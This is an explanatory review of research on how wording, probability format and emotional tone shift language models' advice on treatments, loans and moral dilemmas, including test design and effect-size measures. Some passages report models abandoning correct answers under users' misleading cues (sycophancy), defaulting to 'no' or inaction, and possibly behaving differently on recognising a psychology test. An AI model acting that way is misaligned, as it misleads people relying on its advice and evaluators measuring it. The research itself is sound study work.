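# How wording, probability format and emotional tone bias language models in high-stakes decisions

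## What a presentation bias is and how it is measured in a model

A presentation bias is a shift in judgement caused by how a case is worded, while the facts stay the same. Psychologists have documented such shifts in people for more than forty years. They now also matter in large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask these systems about treatments, loans and lawsuits.

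*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models with pairs of messages that state the same odds in different words. For example, a pair might come from a patient with a chronic condition who asks whether to start a treatment that a doctor has recommended. One message says the treatment has a 60% chance of a good result (a gain frame), and the other says it has a 40% chance of not bringing one (a loss frame). The model has to answer yes, no or uncertain, and rate the risk of going ahead from 1 to 5. If it answers "yes, risk 2" to the first message and "uncertain, risk 3" to the second, something other than the odds has changed its advice.

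### Why the description should not matter

Description invariance is the principle that a decision should stay the same when the same facts are described differently. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) ranks it among the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Theorists had already given up some of the other assumptions. Several had dropped transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but nobody had proposed dropping invariance. Most theories assume it without stating it, because a theory that represents a gamble as a set of outcomes and probabilities doesn't include how the gamble was phrased. The paper counts two descriptions as the same if the person deciding would, on reflection, see them as the same problem.

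If a model recommends the treatment under one wording and advises against it under the other, at most one of those answers is the best advice for this patient. The change of answer therefore reveals an error, even though nobody knows the right answer. Tversky and Kahneman's earlier paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), offers an analogy. A traveller in the mountains notices that one peak looks taller from the first bend in the road and the other looks taller from the second. The traveller can tell without a map that at least one impression is wrong.

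Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that the analogy is limited, because preferences have no outside standard comparable to a mountain's true height. They also accepted that acting on the first description available can be a reasonable way to save effort. But inconsistency can leave people worse off, as one of their experiments shows. They asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, a larger win and a smaller loss at the same odds. When the researchers showed another 86 people the combined bets, all of them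 chose the better one.

### The disease problem and the kinds of framing

Nearly all later work on framing, in people and in models, builds on a problem in the 1981 paper. Respondents imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
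|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people saved: 72% chose it | One-third chance that all 600 live, two-thirds that none do: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people die: 22% chose it | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds that all 600 do: 78% |

The two rows describe the same programmes, because if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. Every option leaves 200 survivors on average. Someone who prefers the sure option in the first row should also prefer it in the second, yet the majority switched to the gamble.

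Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life or dollar counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. Losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so the gamble looks better than 400 certain deaths.

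The pattern extends beyond students and invented epidemics. In a study of lung cancer treatments that the 1986 paper describes, the share of respondents who preferred radiation to surgery rose from 18% to 44% when the researchers gave the statistics as deaths instead of survivals, and experienced physicians were no less affected than patients. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, counts hundreds of studies that found the effect. But according to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, it can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options mention the good part of an outcome, the bad part or both.

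The patient's question about a treatment differs in kind from the disease problem. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted framing into three types:

- Risky-choice framing offers a sure option and a gamble, as the disease problem does, and words both as gains or both as losses.
- Attribute framing describes one property of one thing by its good or its bad side. Minced beef is 80% lean or 20% fat.
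- Goal framing concerns an act, and stresses either the benefit of doing it or the harm of leaving it undone. A leaflet might promise that screening catches tumours early, or warn that people who skip it may find out late.

The 60% and 40% prompts are examples of attribute framing. They do not offer a choice between a sure option and a gamble, so a model that becomes cautious under the loss wording is not showing the risk-seeking that people show in the disease problem, and prospect theory's explanation of that risk-seeking does not apply. In people, Kühberger judges attribute framing to be reliable, although he knew of no meta-analysis of its size. The meta-analyses he cites for goal framing report very small and mostly insignificant effects.

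All three types assume that the two descriptions are equivalent. Much research on political communication instead uses what Kühberger, following an earlier typology, calls emphasis framing, in which the descriptions are not equivalent. For example, aid to the poor can be described as a humanitarian act or as a government expense, and each description brings a different reason to mind. Changing one's mind in response does not violate description invariance. Even "60% success" and "40% failure" may not be fully equivalent, since a speaker's choice of frame may itself carry information.

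### How a test is built

To test a model for a presentation bias, researchers give it two prompts that differ in only one element. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) uses templates to build these pairs. Its test for anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, asks a manager what share of a resource to allocate to some purpose. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, for example, 87%. Software fills in the details of the scenario once and copies them into both prompts, so they don't differ in any other way. Each prompt goes to the model in a separate call, so the model has no access to the other version when it answers. Models also tend to favour options by their place in a list, so the researchers reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests.

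Matching is harder when the tester adds material instead of rewording it. An emotional story makes a prompt longer, and length alone might shift the answer. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) therefore compared each story with a neutral passage, such as one about a botanical garden, whose length was within 10% of the story's. They write the condition for a steady model M as M(x, n₀) = M(x, n₁), where x is the facts that bear on the decision and n₀ and n₁ are two passages that do not. This test is fair only if the passages are irrelevant to the decision. A story of hardship may suggest unstable income, which a lender could properly consider, so Chun and Elkins wrote their stories to avoid such hints.

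A model's answers also vary by chance. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each from a set of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how readily it draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software should always take the most likely token, so identical prompts should give identical answers, but in practice they sometimes don't. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on each prompt at temperature 0, and two runs of the same prompt gave different recommendations in 7.12% of comparisons. A difference between framings has to exceed this same-prompt disagreement before it counts as an effect of the frame. For their main experiment, Chun and Elkins set the temperature to 0.7, which is closer to everyday use, ran each prompt 20 times and compared the full distributions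 of answers. They also ran a second round at temperature 0 as a check.

A model's answer can also stay the same because nothing would change it. For example, a model that denies every loan will do so with or without an emotional appeal. Careful tests therefore include a positive control, a version of the case in which a relevant fact changes and the decision should change with it. In one of Chun and Elkins's scenarios, an applicant for a mortgage refinance has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires at least 680, so the right answer is to deny. In the positive control, the score is 700 and the right answer is to approve.

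The eight models tested, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, passed 82.2% of these checks. Four financial and medical scenarios had pass rates of 97% or more, but two appeals over student grades, which depended on whether the paperwork was good enough, had pass rates of only 44.1% and 55.3%. If a model keeps its answer despite an emotional story in those two scenarios, that is weak evidence that it resists emotional tone, because the models' answers were wrong about half the time even after the evidence had changed.

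### How researchers score a shift

Suppose a tester has N pairs of answers. Write y_G and y_L for the recommendations under the gain and the loss frame, and r_G and r_L for the risk ratings. The expression 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Zhang and colleagues' three main measures, averaged over all pairs, are then:

- Category change = (1/N) Σ 1[y_G ≠ y_L]
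- Direct reversal = (1/N) Σ 1[one answer is yes and the other is no]
- Mean rating shift = (1/N) Σ (r_L − r_G)

In an example with ten pairs, six give matching recommendations, three move from yes to uncertain and one moves from yes to no. The category change rate is 40% and the direct reversal rate is 10%. If the loss frame raises the risk rating by one point in four pairs, lowers it by one point in a fifth and leaves the rest unchanged, the mean rating shift is (4 − 1)/10, or 0.3 points. The same answers would make this model look far steadier in a study that reported only direct reversals than in one that reported category changes.

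The mean rating shift is signed, so increases and decreases cancel out. Chun and Elkins therefore report two numbers for approvals and denials. Decision drift is the approval rate with the emotional story minus the approval rate with the neutral passage. The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the two decisions differ. If emotional stories cause five applicants to lose a loan and five others to gain one, drift is zero, but the flip rate counts all ten changed decisions.

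Unsigned measures have the opposite weakness, since they count noise as bias. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that picked answers at random. Its average score was about zero with signs kept, as it should be. When the signs were removed, it scored 0.54 on a scale that runs up to 1, higher than any of the 20 real models.

To compare results across different scales, researchers convert them to effect sizes. Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, gives the two that recur in this field. Cohen's d is for averages:

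d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / standard deviation

A shift of 0.3 points in a severity rating is a d of 0.5 if ratings typically spread by 0.6 points, and only 0.2 if they spread by 1.5. So d depends on how varied the tester's cases are as well as on the model. Cohen's h is for proportions:

h = 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₂

Suppose a model recommends treatment in 50% of cases under one frame and 40% under the other. Then 2·arcsin√0.5 is 1.571 radians and 2·arcsin√0.4 is 1.369, so h is about 0.20 (the statistics library statsmodels gives 0.2014). The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a difference of a few percentage points can be large in practice. For example, 10% against 5% also gives an h of about 0.2, because the gap is only 5 points but one rate is double the other. For the disease problem, where 72% chose the sure option under one wording and 22% under the other, h is about 1.05.

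By Cohen's convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, for both d and h. He set these values by judgement and meant a medium effect to be visible to a careful observer. They are a poor guide to clinical importance. A "small" h of 0.2 can mean that a model advises ten more patients in every hundred against a treatment because of a change in wording.

Small effects also take a lot of data to detect. According to Cohen's tables, an 80% chance of detecting an h of 0.2 requires 392 independent cases per condition. Chun and Elkins calculate that with 20 runs per condition, a standard test could reliably detect only a gap of 44 percentage points or more, so they pooled thousands of answers and relied mainly on statistics that directly measure the evidence for "no effect". A test that finds no significant shift is therefore good evidence that there is none only if the sample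 was large enough to detect one.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Researchers investigate where a bias comes from by comparing two stages of the same model, the base model and the instruction-tuned model. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The base model continues a text, with no particular tendency to answer questions or obey requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an instruction-tuned assistant. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement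 learning to train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this aligns a model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. Developers have since varied the method, for example by letting an AI system do the ranking, but all the assistants that the public uses have been trained with some version of it.

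A bias already in the base model probably came from human writing, while one that appears only after tuning may come from rewarding answers that people like. Evidence so far supports both explanations. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that models largely kept the cognitive biases of their base model even when the researchers swapped the instruction data.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found nearly the reverse for misleading cues, such as a user's remark that a wrong option seems right. They counted the cases in which a model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the wrong option with it. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B did so 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. Three other model families showed a similar gap, but in the fifth, Qwen-2.5-7B,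 the base version switched more often than the tuned one, possibly because its developers had used tuned models to filter and write some of the pretraining text. A base model that answers fewer questions correctly without the cue also has fewer chances to switch, but this can hardly explain the difference between 11 and 5,950.

Both findings may be right, because giving way to a hint is a different behaviour from reacting to a gain or loss frame, and Gupta and colleagues did not test reactions to framing. It is also hard to run the same decision test on base and tuned models. The base model that Chun and Elkins tested broke out of its assigned role in 68.3% of responses, compared with 0.2% for tuned models, so most results on high-stakes decisions cover only tuned models.

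### Consistency and correctness

All of these scores compare a model's answers with one another, so a model can score well while giving bad advice. For example, a model that replies "uncertain" to every patient has a category change of zero. Malberg and colleagues found a similar case in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model they tested. Its average bias was surprisingly low, but it failed to choose an option in 33% of the tests, and they doubted that the low score reflected sound reasoning.

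A test can also measure correctness if its scenarios have right answers. Chun and Elkins wrote explicit rules, so each of their cases has a right answer, and a credit score of 672 fails however the case is worded. This makes the cases less realistic, since many medical and financial choices do not depend on a single threshold. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios are closer to what people actually ask, but most of them leave out what the person values and how bad a failure would be, and without that information nobody can judge whether the advice is right.

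Invariance also doesn't determine which of the two answers a model should give. Tversky and Kahneman noted that a demand for coherence requires people to resolve an inconsistency but doesn't specify how. If a model answers "yes" to the patient who writes "60%" and "uncertain" to the patient who writes "40%", a developer can make it consistent by changing both answers to "yes" or both to "uncertain". Either change improves the score equally, but the patients get different advice.

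## The view that models take over human biases and often enlarge them

According to one view, language models learn presentation biases from human writing and ratings, so a model treats "90% survive" and "10% die" differently because people do. Many who hold this view add that the model's reaction is often stronger than people's. If they are right, a hospital that asks a model for a second opinion may get an answer that repeats the first doctor's error and enlarges it.

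### A lung cancer case in two wordings

In the best-known medical study, *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, published in NEJM AI, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro on ten biases that can affect doctors. They wrote two versions of a short clinical case for each bias. Before each case, they instructed the model to answer as a clinician with a given specialty, gender, workplace and number of years in practice. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, a news report on the study, says there were 500 of these invented clinicians. Each one answered both versions of all ten cases in free text.

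In one case the question was whether to operate on a lung cancer. GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave survival statistics, and in 12% when it gave the matching mortality statistics. As a Cohen's h, the difference is:

h = 2·arcsin√0.75 − 2·arcsin√0.12 = 2.094 − 0.707 ≈ 1.39

For people's switch in the disease problem, h was about 1.05.

GPT-4's answers shifted in other cases too. It listed pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, as a possible diagnosis every time when the first sentence mentioned that the patient was coughing up blood, but in 26% of answers when that sentence mentioned the patient's chronic lung disease instead. It rated one emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85% of answers if the patient later died, and in none if the patient recovered. Petrova reports a strong bias in nine of the ten cases.

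Doctors had faced a similar question about surgery four decades earlier. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), the study whose overall result Tversky and Kahneman quoted, 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with other chronic conditions imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. *Puzzle*, a teaching exercise from Statistics.com, gives the physicians' figures.

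| Who answered | Surgery, survival wording | Surgery, mortality wording | Gap | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (1982) | 84% | 50% | 34 points | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 75% | 12% | 63 points | 1.39 |

GPT-4's shift was nearly twice as large as the physicians' on both measures. Wang and Redelmeier concluded that generative AI can have larger biases than practising clinicians.

However, the physicians chose a treatment for themselves, while GPT-4 played a clinician recommending one to somebody else. GPT-4 also wrote the answers for all 500 invented clinicians, and Wang and Redelmeier found that the clinicians' characteristics made little difference, so the answers are not 500 independent opinions. The result is strong evidence that GPT-4 answered this case differently under the two wordings, but much weaker evidence of how much its answers would have changed on another lung cancer case.

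Both models are now several generations old, so the figures are best read as history. An earlier paper, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), tested GPT-3 on versions of the disease problem. GPT-3 chose the gamble more often when the prompt described the outcomes as deaths than when it described them as lives saved. In one version, the rates were 60.0% for deaths and 11.3% for lives saved.

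Wording still changes the answers of some models newer than GPT-4, but not of every kind of model. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested several model families with two logically equivalent prompts, and the share of answers choosing one of the two options rose from 4.3% with one prompt to 68.8% with the other. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), two of the six models kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points between gain and loss wording even when they could read extra information about the case. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Ge and colleagues, which found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were largely insensitive to the wording.

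### Moral dilemmas, with people and models side by side

Wang and Redelmeier took their human data from older research. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) recruited their own participants and gave them the same dilemmas as the models.

In their first study, researchers compared language models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 participants, a representative sample of the US population. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. The other 13 set the costs and benefits of an act against a moral rule, such as whether to allow a medically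 assisted suicide. In these, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and more often than the participants did. Psychologists call a preference for inaction omission bias. It is common in people, so the study is a good fit for the claim that models enlarge human biases.

The second study, with 474 participants, also varied the wording of the questions. Suppose one employee asks "Should I report my boss?" and another in the same position asks "Should I keep quiet?" An adviser who favours reporting should answer yes to the first and no to the second. Most of the models leaned towards "no" whatever the question, so their advice could reverse with the wording. People showed no such lean. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the exception.

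Because these dilemmas may have been too artificial, the researchers adapted everyday conflicts for the third study, such as a choice between time with a partner and time with friends, from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. They recruited 491 people. Both biases appeared again in the models, but according to Dolan neither appeared in the participants.

The tendency to say "no" is a clear failure of description invariance, and it matters to anyone who asks a model for advice. If people don't have this tendency, it can't be an enlarged human bias, but it can be mistaken for one. In many dilemmas "no" means "don't act", so a model that merely favours the word will seem to favour inaction. Only a test that reverses the question can distinguish the two biases.

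Not all models have a strong bias towards inaction, either. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes asking two OpenAI models 1,000 times each for advice on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5% of answers and advised against it in 30.7%. The reasoning model o1-mini advised pulling it in 99.2%. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never advised it and o1-mini did so in 40.1% of answers. Because "yes" meant acting in both questions, the results can't show how much of GPT-4o's caution came from a bias towards answering "no". But o1-mini's answers to the lever question show no bias towards either inaction or "no".

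### Many biases in many models

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. Their test set had 200 scenarios for each bias and five variants of each scenario, or 30,000 tests.

In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), Knipper, Knipper and colleagues tested eight biases in 45 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-R1 and many small open models. They worked with psychologists on 220 templates, filled each in 25 ways, wrote every scenario at five levels of detail, and collected almost 2.9 million answers. Depending on the case, between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers matched the bias under test. Larger models tended to resist bias better. More detail in the prompt reduced most biases, by up to 14.9%, but made models up to 8.8% more inclined to blame a person's character for what circumstances could explain. On the framing questions,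 Microsoft's Phi-4 avoided the biased answer in 82.2% of cases, and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini did so in 26.2%.

To get these percentages, Knipper and colleagues counted biased answers and did not subtract the rate under a neutral wording, so a figure of 50% does not mean that wording changed half of the decisions. One of the framing questions, for example, offers two surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The biased answer is the second surgeon, whose figure sounds better although 17% of the patients do badly. A model choosing at random would give that answer half the time.

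Some of the items are also open to dispute. In one, the model chooses between 100 coins for certain and a gamble worth 150 on average, and taking the sure coins counts as bias, though a cautious person could take them every time without being inconsistent. Malberg and colleagues' survey is better evidence that biases are widespread, because it uses paired prompts on which a model that answers at random scores about zero for bias.

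In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether models react to framing as people do. They pointed out that earlier studies had used invented text or had tested people and models on different material. They took 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, half clearly positive and half clearly negative, and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite feeling to each. For instance, "I won the highest prize" could become "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". Five people and eleven models judged whether each new sentence was positive or negative overall.

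The sentences that changed people's verdicts also tended to change the models' verdicts. The correlation was at least 0.52 for every model, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in the pattern and 0 would mean none. People and nearly all the models also reacted more to a hopeful clause added to bad news than to a discouraging clause added to good news. Larger models generally matched the human pattern more closely, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o matched it least.

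This is good evidence that models read tone much as people do. It doesn't show much about errors, because losing all one's friends is a new fact and a good reason to change the verdict. Lior and colleagues acknowledge that their broad definition of framing includes added information.

### Human text as the origin

If models do share human biases, they could have got them from their training text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) say in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that a model trained to predict words tends to reproduce the patterns that recur most often. Suppose that writers mostly mention survival rates when they recommend an operation and mortality rates when they warn against one. A model trained on such text would learn to continue the two kinds of passage differently, even if it had no dislike of losses.

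In earlier research, the framing effect seemed to disappear when people read the problem in a foreign language. The usual explanation was that a foreign language creates emotional distance. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) proposes that part of the effect in people comes from associations between words, which are stronger in one's native language. If so, a model could acquire that part from text alone.

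*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* is the most direct test of where the biases come from. The researchers trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each pairing three times with different random seeds, which gave twelve models, then scored every model on 32 biases and treated the scores as a profile. The profiles should group by dataset if instruction data creates the biases, and by base model if the base model matters more.

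The models grouped more by base model than by instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.104 for groups with the same base model, 0.028 for groups with the same instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Even the highest of these scores is low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers showed the same pattern. Individual biases also varied with the random seed, and some were strong under one seed and nearly vanished under another.

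The experiment doesn't isolate human text as the cause, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training text. The authors say the mechanism is still unclear.

A model might also learn about a bias from descriptions of it, since the disease problem appears in many textbooks. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings when the prompt did not name the framing effect. When the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option 99.4% of the time under the gain wording and 37.5% under the loss wording, a difference of 61.9 percentage points. The difference rose to 78.7 points on newly invented problems outside medicine.

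If the model had simply recalled the famous result, the effect would have been largest on the original problem. The authors suggest that the model had learned the structure of the effect and could apply it to new material, but they could not rule out that it recognised a psychology test and behaved accordingly. Either way, the finding weakens part of the evidence for inherited bias, because a model that shows a textbook effect when the prompt is an obvious test for it may not show the effect when a patient asks for advice.

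### Later training as the origin

Other results point to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared models before and after it. One of their tests concerned the certainty effect, people's special liking for a sure thing. It asks for two choices:

- a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000
- an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain

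The second choice multiplies both chances in the first by four, so under expected utility theory anyone who takes the $4,000 gamble in the first should also take it in the second, but many people switch to the sure $3,000. The researchers also tested belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. A score of 1 means the strongest possible bias in the human direction, 0 means no bias, and −1 means the strongest possible bias in the opposite direction.

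| Bias | GPT-3 DaVinci → text-DaVinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

Every score rose, though the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The Mistral comparison is cleaner than the GPT-3 one because OpenAI has not published everything that changed between its two versions.

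Low scores for a base model do not prove that it was unbiased. In a test with three products, the original DaVinci almost always chose whichever option came last, and a model that chooses by position can hardly show a preference for certainty. Belief bias also requires some ability to judge arguments, and among the GPT-3 versions it grew as accuracy on the logic improved. The researchers also had to infer the base models' choices from the probabilities they assigned to preset answers, because these models kept producing questions instead of answers. Part of the rise in measured bias may therefore reflect models becoming able to do the task.

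The fourth study by Cheung and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong omission bias and a strong tendency to say "no". Centaur had also had further training, so further training in general was not the cause. The more likely cause is training towards what a company and its users regard as good chatbot behaviour, as Maier concluded.

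These results conflict less than they seem to. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* swapped one instruction dataset for another and compared only tuned models. It shows that the choice between those datasets mattered little, but not how much tuning itself matters. The swap also did not involve training on human ratings, which may have produced the "no" tendency. The base model could determine which biases a system is prone to, while tuning determines how strongly they show. But tuning does not always strengthen them. With tuning, OLMo's certainty score moved from 0.00 to −0.13 and its score for belief bias on valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32, both away from the human pattern.

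The two routes also differ in what a model learns from people. It can learn how people decide from text, while ratings train it to give the answers people like to receive. A rater with no bias toward answering "no" may still reward cautious replies, which would explain how human feedback can produce a bias that people themselves don't have.

### Where models and people part ways

Some model errors differ from human errors in kind or direction, which we would not expect if models simply took over human biases. Itzhak and colleagues tested Flan-T5-XXL, a tuned model, and found that it chose the more expensive of two products almost every time. They then added a decoy, a third product that cost even more and was no better in any respect. People shown such a decoy tend to move towards the product that beats it, but Flan-T5-XXL sometimes chose the decoy itself.

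Gemini 1.0 Pro also departed from the human pattern in the NEJM AI study. Petrova reports that it showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case. In a case about giving in to pressure, it became less likely to order a test when someone asked for it, whereas a doctor would become more likely to order it. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B reversed its framing effect when the researchers both named the effect and gave the model a persona, and it preferred the gamble under the gain wording.

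Language models do not show some well-known human errors, such as base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test. If one person in a thousand has the disease and the test wrongly flags five in a hundred healthy people, most positive results are false alarms, and clinicians often overlook this. GPT-4 took the disease's rarity into account in 94% of answers to one version of Wang and Redelmeier's case and 93% to the other. It probably did so because the problem has a standard formula it could apply, whereas no formula determines whether to accept an operation.

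A model with arbitrary sensitivities would still lean the human way on about half of all biases by chance. GPT-4 did so on nine out of ten, which chance would not readily produce, so the result supports the inheritance view for that model. Gemini's mixed record supports it much less. A list of human biases is therefore a useful but incomplete starting point for testing models. A hospital that checked only for effects known from psychology would not look for a tendency to pick the last option or to say "no".

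### Comparing the size of a bias in people and models

Testing whether models enlarge human biases requires a common measure for models and people, but the usual effect sizes work badly when a model's answers hardly vary. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, rated a medicine's effectiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. It gave a 5 in all 11 trials with positive wording and a 4 in all 11 with negative wording, while people averaged 5.2 and 4.6.

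ChatGPT's shift was 1 point and the human shift was 0.6 points. Cohen's d for people is about 0.85, assuming the two groups were the same size. It can't be calculated for ChatGPT, because the answers had no spread and the formula would require dividing by zero. If one of ChatGPT's 22 ratings had differed by a point, d would be very large, but it would reflect the uniformity of the answers more than the strength of the bias.

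Even the shift in points can mislead here, because ChatGPT answered in whole numbers and couldn't show a change smaller than one point. If 5 was only slightly more probable than 4 under the positive wording, a small change in those probabilities could make 4 the more probable answer. A model that nearly always gives its most probable answer would then change every rating from 5 to 4. Eleven repetitions of one question also provide no evidence about other questions.

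The percentages are also hard to compare because the physicians' 34-point gap came from hundreds of different people, while GPT-4's 63-point gap came from one system answering many times. GPT-4's result is therefore more like the behaviour of a single doctor than that of a profession. The physicians' gap could mean that the wording would have completely changed the minds of a third of them and had no effect on the rest. If so, each doctor in that third would be more biased on this question than GPT-4 was. The invented clinicians were meant to add variety, but they hardly differed from one another. Separate models also vary less than people do. In Lior and colleagues' study, the variance of the answers was 0.108 across models and 0.137 across the crowdworkers.

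The human figure is open to dispute. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) starts from a pattern that reverses the classical framing effect and examines whether the way medical studies formulate the decision problem could explain it. The human effect in the disease problem also depends on how the options are described. GPT-4's shift looks like twice the human bias when compared with the 1982 physicians, but it would be a different error if compared with a group whose preferences ran the other way.

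Cheung and colleagues gave people and models identical questions, so they did not have to borrow a human baseline, but the layout of the questions can still distort such a comparison. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work that had compared the moral preferences of models with those of people. They found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' answers substantially, and concluded that the earlier findings no longer stood. The measured gap between models and people therefore depends partly on the tester's choice of labels. The comparison by Cheung and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, because the biases they found recurred across several sets of dilemmas and ways of prompting.

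## The view that models are steadier than people where rules decide

Many institutional decisions follow a written rule, unlike a dilemma about assisted suicide, which has no written right answer. A lender may set a minimum credit score, and a triage protocol may state the oxygen level at which a patient moves to the front of the queue. Chun and Elkins argue that language models are much steadier than people in decisions like these. In their experiments, an emotional story hardly changed a model's decision when the prompt stated the rule.

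They call this a paradox because small differences in wording can easily change models' answers elsewhere. Elkins and Chun (2025), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, audited the ethical decisions of 23 models and found them systematically sensitive to negation, so a model may contradict itself when "should they?" becomes "should they not?". Training on human ratings is another reason to expect models to be swayed, since a desperate plea makes it fairly clear which answer the writer wants.

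### One mortgage application in three versions

In Chun and Elkins's mortgage scenario, the prompt tells the model to act as a loan underwriter and gives it four rules. The credit score must be at least 680, debt must be no more than 40% of income, the stated income must match the tax documents within 5%, and hardship stories do not count. The applicant meets the income rule and has a debt ratio of 38.5%, but the credit score is 672, which is too low.

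The model receives the case in one of three versions: with a hardship story, with the neutral passage, or with the score raised to 700. In the story, the applicant vividly describes insecure housing and personal danger. When the score was 672, the models approved the application only 0.4 percentage points more often with the hardship story than with the neutral passage.

The other eight scenarios work the same way. Two concern loans, three are appeals over student grades and three are triage cases. In triage, the model must give priority to a patient whose blood oxygen is below 92%, whose pulse is above 120 or below 50, or who is unresponsive or newly confused. A patient with an oxygen level of 96% and a pulse of 88 has to wait, however distressed they sound in the description. In six of the nine scenarios the right answer is to refuse or to wait, so a model swayed by a plea could get them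 wrong.

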